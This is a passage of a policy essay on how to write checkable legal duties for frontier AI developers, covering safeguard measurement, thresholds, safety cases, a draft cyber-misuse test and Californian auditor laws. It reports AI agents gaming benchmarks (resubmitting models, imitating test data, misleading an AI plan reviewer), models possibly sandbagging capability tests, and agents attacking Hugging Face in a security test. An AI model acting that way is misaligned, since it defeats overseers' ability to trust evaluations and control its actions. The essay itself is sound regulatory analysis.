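Supporters of a duty to measure safeguards argue that without measurement, a developer can call its filter "robust" and nobody can show that it is wrong. The history of hearing protectors supports them. The ratings on the labels were badly misleading, but they came from a published procedure, so researchers could make similar measurements in factories. Regulators could then cut the labeled rating in half, which they could not have done with a promise of "effective protection".

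Critics reply that a required number changes what companies produce and buy. Even the discount for earplugs may have had this effect. ISHN warns that if buyers can count only half the rating, most will choose the highest-rated protector, which may block too much sound when worn properly. Similarly, an AI developer might choose the filter that does best on the official test over one that works better against real attackers.

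In the study by Chen and colleagues, the researchers caught agents cheating on their tests in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, or tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed their plans. Only the resubmissions got near the top of the rankings. A developer could likewise retest a safeguard until it passed a legal threshold. If an inadequate safeguard had a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, it would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in seven attempts.

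Supporters can answer that this is a reason to require better measurements, since a regulator could ask for the results of every attempt and keep some tests secret. The study gives them some support, because methods the agents developed on several benchmarks also worked on one they had never seen. The critics' harder objection is that a test can cover only failures people already know about. Chen and colleagues accept that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, but a general duty would still have to cover them.

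On balance, the evidence supports requiring developers to measure and report what their safeguards achieve, along with their side effects and the uncertainty in the results. It doesn't yet support requiring the same minimum reduction in failure rate for every model. That rule would penalise developers whose models were safer to begin with, and testing with easier requests could turn a failing result into a pass. Setting a maximum failure rate with the safeguard in place would avoid penalising those developers, but the result would still depend on how difficult the test requests were.

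A regulator could also discount a laboratory result before relying on it for a major decision, as OSHA does with earplug ratings when it considers whether employers should make their machines quieter. To choose the size of the discount, the regulator would need to know how often safeguards fail in real use. Researchers got that information for earplugs by going into factories, but for AI, most of it is in the developers' records.

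## How could a frontier AI duty be written so that it can be checked?

An inspector needs a definite standard to compare a developer's results with. Who can change that standard also matters, because a developer that can move its own threshold can avoid ever being in breach. A legislature can choose among four designs.

| Who fixes the number | Who can change it | What an inspector has to establish |
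|---|---|---|
| The legislature, in a statute | The legislature | Whether the result crosses the number |
| A regulator or standards body | The same body, by a set procedure | Whether the result crosses the number |
| The developer, in a published framework | The developer | Whether the developer kept to its own number |
| Nobody, because the developer submits a safety case | Not applicable | Whether the argument and evidence are good enough |

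### Statute, regulator or developer

Putting a number in a statute prevents developers from quietly weakening it, but makes it slow to correct, as the compute thresholds show. A statute is therefore better suited to the parts of a duty that should rarely change. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, proposes naming five hazards in the statute, including offensive cyber capability and automated AI research. The regulator could add hazards but not remove any.

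ARI would have the regulator set minimum standards for developers' frameworks and review them on a fixed cycle. The regulator could relax a technical requirement as safety research improved, but could never accept a smaller safety margin than before. This rule would protect the standards from being gradually weakened by lobbying, but it would be hard to apply when one test replaces another, because comparing the two margins requires knowing how each test's score relates to harm.

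Developers already use the third design. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a company piloted the first such policy in 2023. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for Californian and EU law, and says it will update the framework as its processes and the legal requirements change.

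A law could make this design stricter without setting the thresholds itself. For example, it could require a developer to wait 90 days (an illustrative figure) before weakening a published threshold, and keep the old threshold for models the developer has already begun to test. If such a law had treated xAI's draft thresholds as binding, xAI could not have dropped them around the time a model exceeded them.

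### Safety cases, from oil platforms to training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, back to older safety-critical industries.

Britain's offshore oil industry is a well-known example. After explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, Lord Cullen led a public inquiry. His 1990 report recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, showing that they had identified and controlled the major hazards. Under the regime that followed, an operator cannot run an installation until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts its safety case.

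It is hard to tell how much the safety cases themselves achieved. The same reforms moved offshore safety from the energy department to HSE and replaced many detailed rules, so a later fall in accidents could have had several causes. Disasters like Piper Alpha are also too rare for a before-and-after count to be informative. The precedent is better evidence that a regulator can run such a system than that the system saves lives.

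AI developers have less evidence to base a safety argument on than offshore engineers, who can calculate how long a wall will withstand a fire. Nobody can calculate how a model will behave in a new situation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the controls around it are strong enough, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The first is the easiest to test, but developers cannot use it once their models are capable of causing a catastrophe. Tests also become less reliable at that point. In a scenario that Anthropic uses to explore safety cases, the developers can no longer rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming in capability tests.

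In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

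The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the proposal covers only this stage of training and not the use of the finished model. It quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI's complexity makes them hard to produce with the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list of safeguards but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give the board and technical staff a veto, and count a model's attempt to cause harm as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

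OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. This is more than an aspiration, but the reviewers it describes all belong to OpenAI or its foundation's board. In the offshore industry, an outside regulator can refuse to accept the safety case. METR's sample framework comes closer to this outside check for models that could automate AI research, since both a governance board and a third party must approve the safety case.

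A safety case without an outside reviewer is a well-organised way of meeting a general duty. Adding a reviewer makes it the most flexible of the four designs, but it then depends heavily on the reviewer's skill. Safety cases therefore make most sense for hazards that have no good indicator, with a regulator setting thresholds for hazards that have one.

OpenAI's chief executive and president have suggested a similar combination. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want shared standards with capability limits, and proof of adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to exceed a limit. They do not specify who would enforce the limits.

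### Redrafting one sentence

Under a general duty to "assess and mitigate the risk of serious cyber misuse", a developer could claim compliance by writing a few pages of reassuring prose. The first step in making the duty specific is to choose an indicator.

InfoCom reports that OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a poor choice for a cyber duty because, as OpenAI's chief scientist accepts, its values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. METR's sample framework has a more suitable indicator. Its cyber tier begins when a model can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

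The draft below starts from that tier and adds the other parts one at a time. All the numbers are illustrative, including those taken from METR, and a regulator would have to justify its own.

| Part | Draft text (all numbers illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of 100 simulated attacks that the model completes, each of which takes a median expert about eight hours |
| Test conditions | The regulator draws the tasks from a secret pool. The developer switches off the safeguards and gives the model the best available tools and up to $500 of computing per task |
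| Threshold | The 95 per cent upper limit of the share is 50 per cent or more |
| Required action | Before using the model internally or releasing it, the developer protects it from theft, monitors its use and limits advanced cyber functions to users whose identity it has checked |
| Minimum effect | The developer reports how often attackers succeed with and without the safeguards. With them, the 95 per cent upper limit must be below 5 per cent |
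| Repetition | An evaluator whom the developer did not choose repeats both tests with fresh tasks |
| Reporting | The developer sends the regulator the results of every attempt within ten working days and publishes a summary with the uncertainty |
| Expiry | The test lapses after 12 months, or as soon as a model completes 90 per cent of the tasks. The required action stays in force |
| General duty | Passing the test does not end the duty to assess and mitigate the risk of serious cyber misuse by other routes |

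The threshold uses the upper limit so that uncertainty leads to more caution. A model that completed 42 of the 100 attacks would reach it, because a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would complete 42 or fewer by chance more than one time in 20. In a test of 400, a model would have to complete 184, or 46 per cent, to reach the threshold. A developer that thinks its model is well below the threshold can therefore pay for a longer test to reduce the uncertainty.

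For the minimum effect, suppose each attacker is a skilled tester who has 20 hours to make the model complete one of the attacks. To bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5 per cent, the developer would need 59 attempts with no successes, or 93 attempts with one success. A universal jailbreak should count as a failure whatever the success rate, since real attackers would share it.

The required reduction depends on the model. If 60 per cent of testers succeed without the safeguards, the safeguards have to lower the rate by at least 55 percentage points. If 20 per cent succeed, 15 points are enough.

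The duty should set a separate limit on how far the score from an independent repeat of a test may differ from the original, because even two honestly run tests will rarely give the same score. If the true success rate is 50 per cent, two runs of 100 tasks would differ by more than 15 percentage points only about 3 per cent of the time. The regulator could ask for an explanation of any difference above 15 points, and use the higher score until it received one.

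### Three difficult cases

Suppose a model completes only 30 of the 100 attacks, so it passes, but criminals use it to send convincing emails to millions of office workers. The test measures technical skill and not the number of attempts, so only the general duty covers this case. A developer that saw the emails in its logs and did nothing would be in breach, though the regulator would find the breach harder to prove than a missed threshold. The draft should also require the developer to propose a new indicator within, say, 90 days of a serious incident that the existing indicator missed.

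The original sentence also mentions only "misuse", so it could leave out harm that no user intends. Nobody was misusing OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes other failures during limited internal use of a long-running model, which the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations before restoring it. "Serious cyber harm, whether or not a user intends it" would be better wording.

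In the second case, the best model's score rises from 55 to 95 per cent within four months. The test lapses and the safeguards stay compulsory, but the regulator can no longer identify models that need even stronger safeguards. This could easily happen. METR last updated its sample framework, which includes the eight-hour tier, in August 2025. A year later, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach "Critical", the highest cyber level in OpenAI's own framework.

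The regulator should therefore prepare a harder set of tasks before it needs them, for example attacks that take an expert 40 hours. If the harder set is late, the developer could submit a safety case to the regulator in the meantime. A safety case is slower and less certain than a test, but it is better than relying on a score that no longer distinguishes between models.

In the third case, the developer disputes the method. It might argue, perhaps correctly, that the simulated networks are unrealistically easy to attack. ARI would halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute. The developer would then gain nothing by prolonging the dispute, but a regulator with a bad test would have a great deal of power. A fairer rule would keep the threshold in force, let the developer also submit results from its preferred test, and require an expert panel to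 decide between the tests within 30 days (again an illustrative figure). If the panel preferred the developer's test, the regulator would adopt it for everyone. The American earplug rules show what can happen when the law has no such procedure.

ARI's emergency rules usefully limit orders to halt a dangerous activity. Such an order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

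### Who would do the checking?

California has begun to regulate the people who check AI companies through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. One of the legislators behind them said that industry should not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit in California without registering. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* summarises the conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors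 must report the results, the limits of the audit and remedies for any deficiencies, and must keep the records for at least ten years.

SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. Once designated, it must report every year on its methods and any funding that could affect its independence.

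Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, the relevant state law is largely SB 53, so an auditor could confirm that the company followed its own framework without assessing whether the framework was strict enough. The California Assembly's *SB 813* analyses an earlier version of the bill, which also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard". That wording would have fitted the cyber draft better.

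The main incentive to have an audit is legal. The first version of SB 813 would have given a developer immunity from civil claims over a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final version, as quoted by Mondaq, makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This change is sensible because an injured person can still argue that the auditor missed something, but it leaves developers unsure what they gain by paying for an audit.

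On 18 September the governor ordered officials to speed up both laws, with registration to start in 2027. He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on whether verifiers should work inside frontier companies and check their risk assessments. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to accept outside evaluators of this kind.

An embedded evaluator can find problems that a test would miss, such as an evaluation that the company never ran or a safeguard that fails in daily use. ARI compares the role to the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest American banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers, but an evaluator working under a voluntary pledge depends on the company for access. The law should protect that access, let evaluators report directly to the regulator, and require them to rotate before they become too close to the staff.

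Who chooses the evaluator also matters. New York's hiring audits showed that employers can pay for an audit and then keep an awkward result to themselves. Under ARI's proposal, if a market in private verification develops, each developer would eventually have two verifiers for each hazard, one selected by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would still do some examinations itself so that it could reproduce the verifiers' work, and it would always decide whether a developer's framework was strict enough.

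Technical standards could specify the test conditions. In the EU, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. For the cyber draft, such a standard could describe how to time the human experts, which tools to give the model and how to grade an attack, much as a schedule to the British noise regulations defines exposure. The tasks themselves should stay secret, or developers could train their models on them.

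Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. OpenAI argues that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", in a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The companies' help would be valuable, but a public authority should still decide how much risk is acceptable.

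### Costs and objections

The tests in the draft would cost little compared with what frontier AI developers spend. At $200 an hour, 59 attempts of 20 hours each would cost $236,000. Timing three experts on each of the 100 eight-hour tasks would cost another $480,000, which the regulator could pay once and spread over all developers. These illustrative figures leave out the cost of building the tasks, but ARI's blueprint would cover only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training.

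Safeguards and delays burden developers far more. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the covered models. Stricter security for research environments also took substantial engineering work and delayed frontier research. The concern about less careful rivals is therefore another reason to apply the duty to every frontier developer. OpenAI now wants this too. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) sets out the company's support for mandatory national requirements based on capabilities.

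According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both Californian laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. This concern about conflicting rules is reasonable, and SB 813 partly addresses it by letting auditors reuse work done for similar requirements. ARI would go further by letting compliance with federal law satisfy any equivalent or weaker state requirement. But waiting until every standard is finished would leave developers to choose their own tests in the meantime.

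A fixed cost of several hundred thousand dollars matters much more to small firms, but a spending threshold exempts most of them. If an exempt firm might still have built a dangerous model, the regulator could offer it the test for free and require the safeguards only if the model reached the test's threshold.

Civil society groups may object that a detailed test lets a company present a pass as proof of safety, and that industry experts will end up writing the test. The draft's general duty partly addresses the first objection, and the law could also forbid companies to advertise a pass as government approval. The second objection is harder to address because few people outside the developers have the necessary skills. Publishing the reasons for each threshold and paying independent researchers to challenge the tests would help. So would ARI's nine-year limit on the whole law, after which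 Congress would have to vote to renew it.
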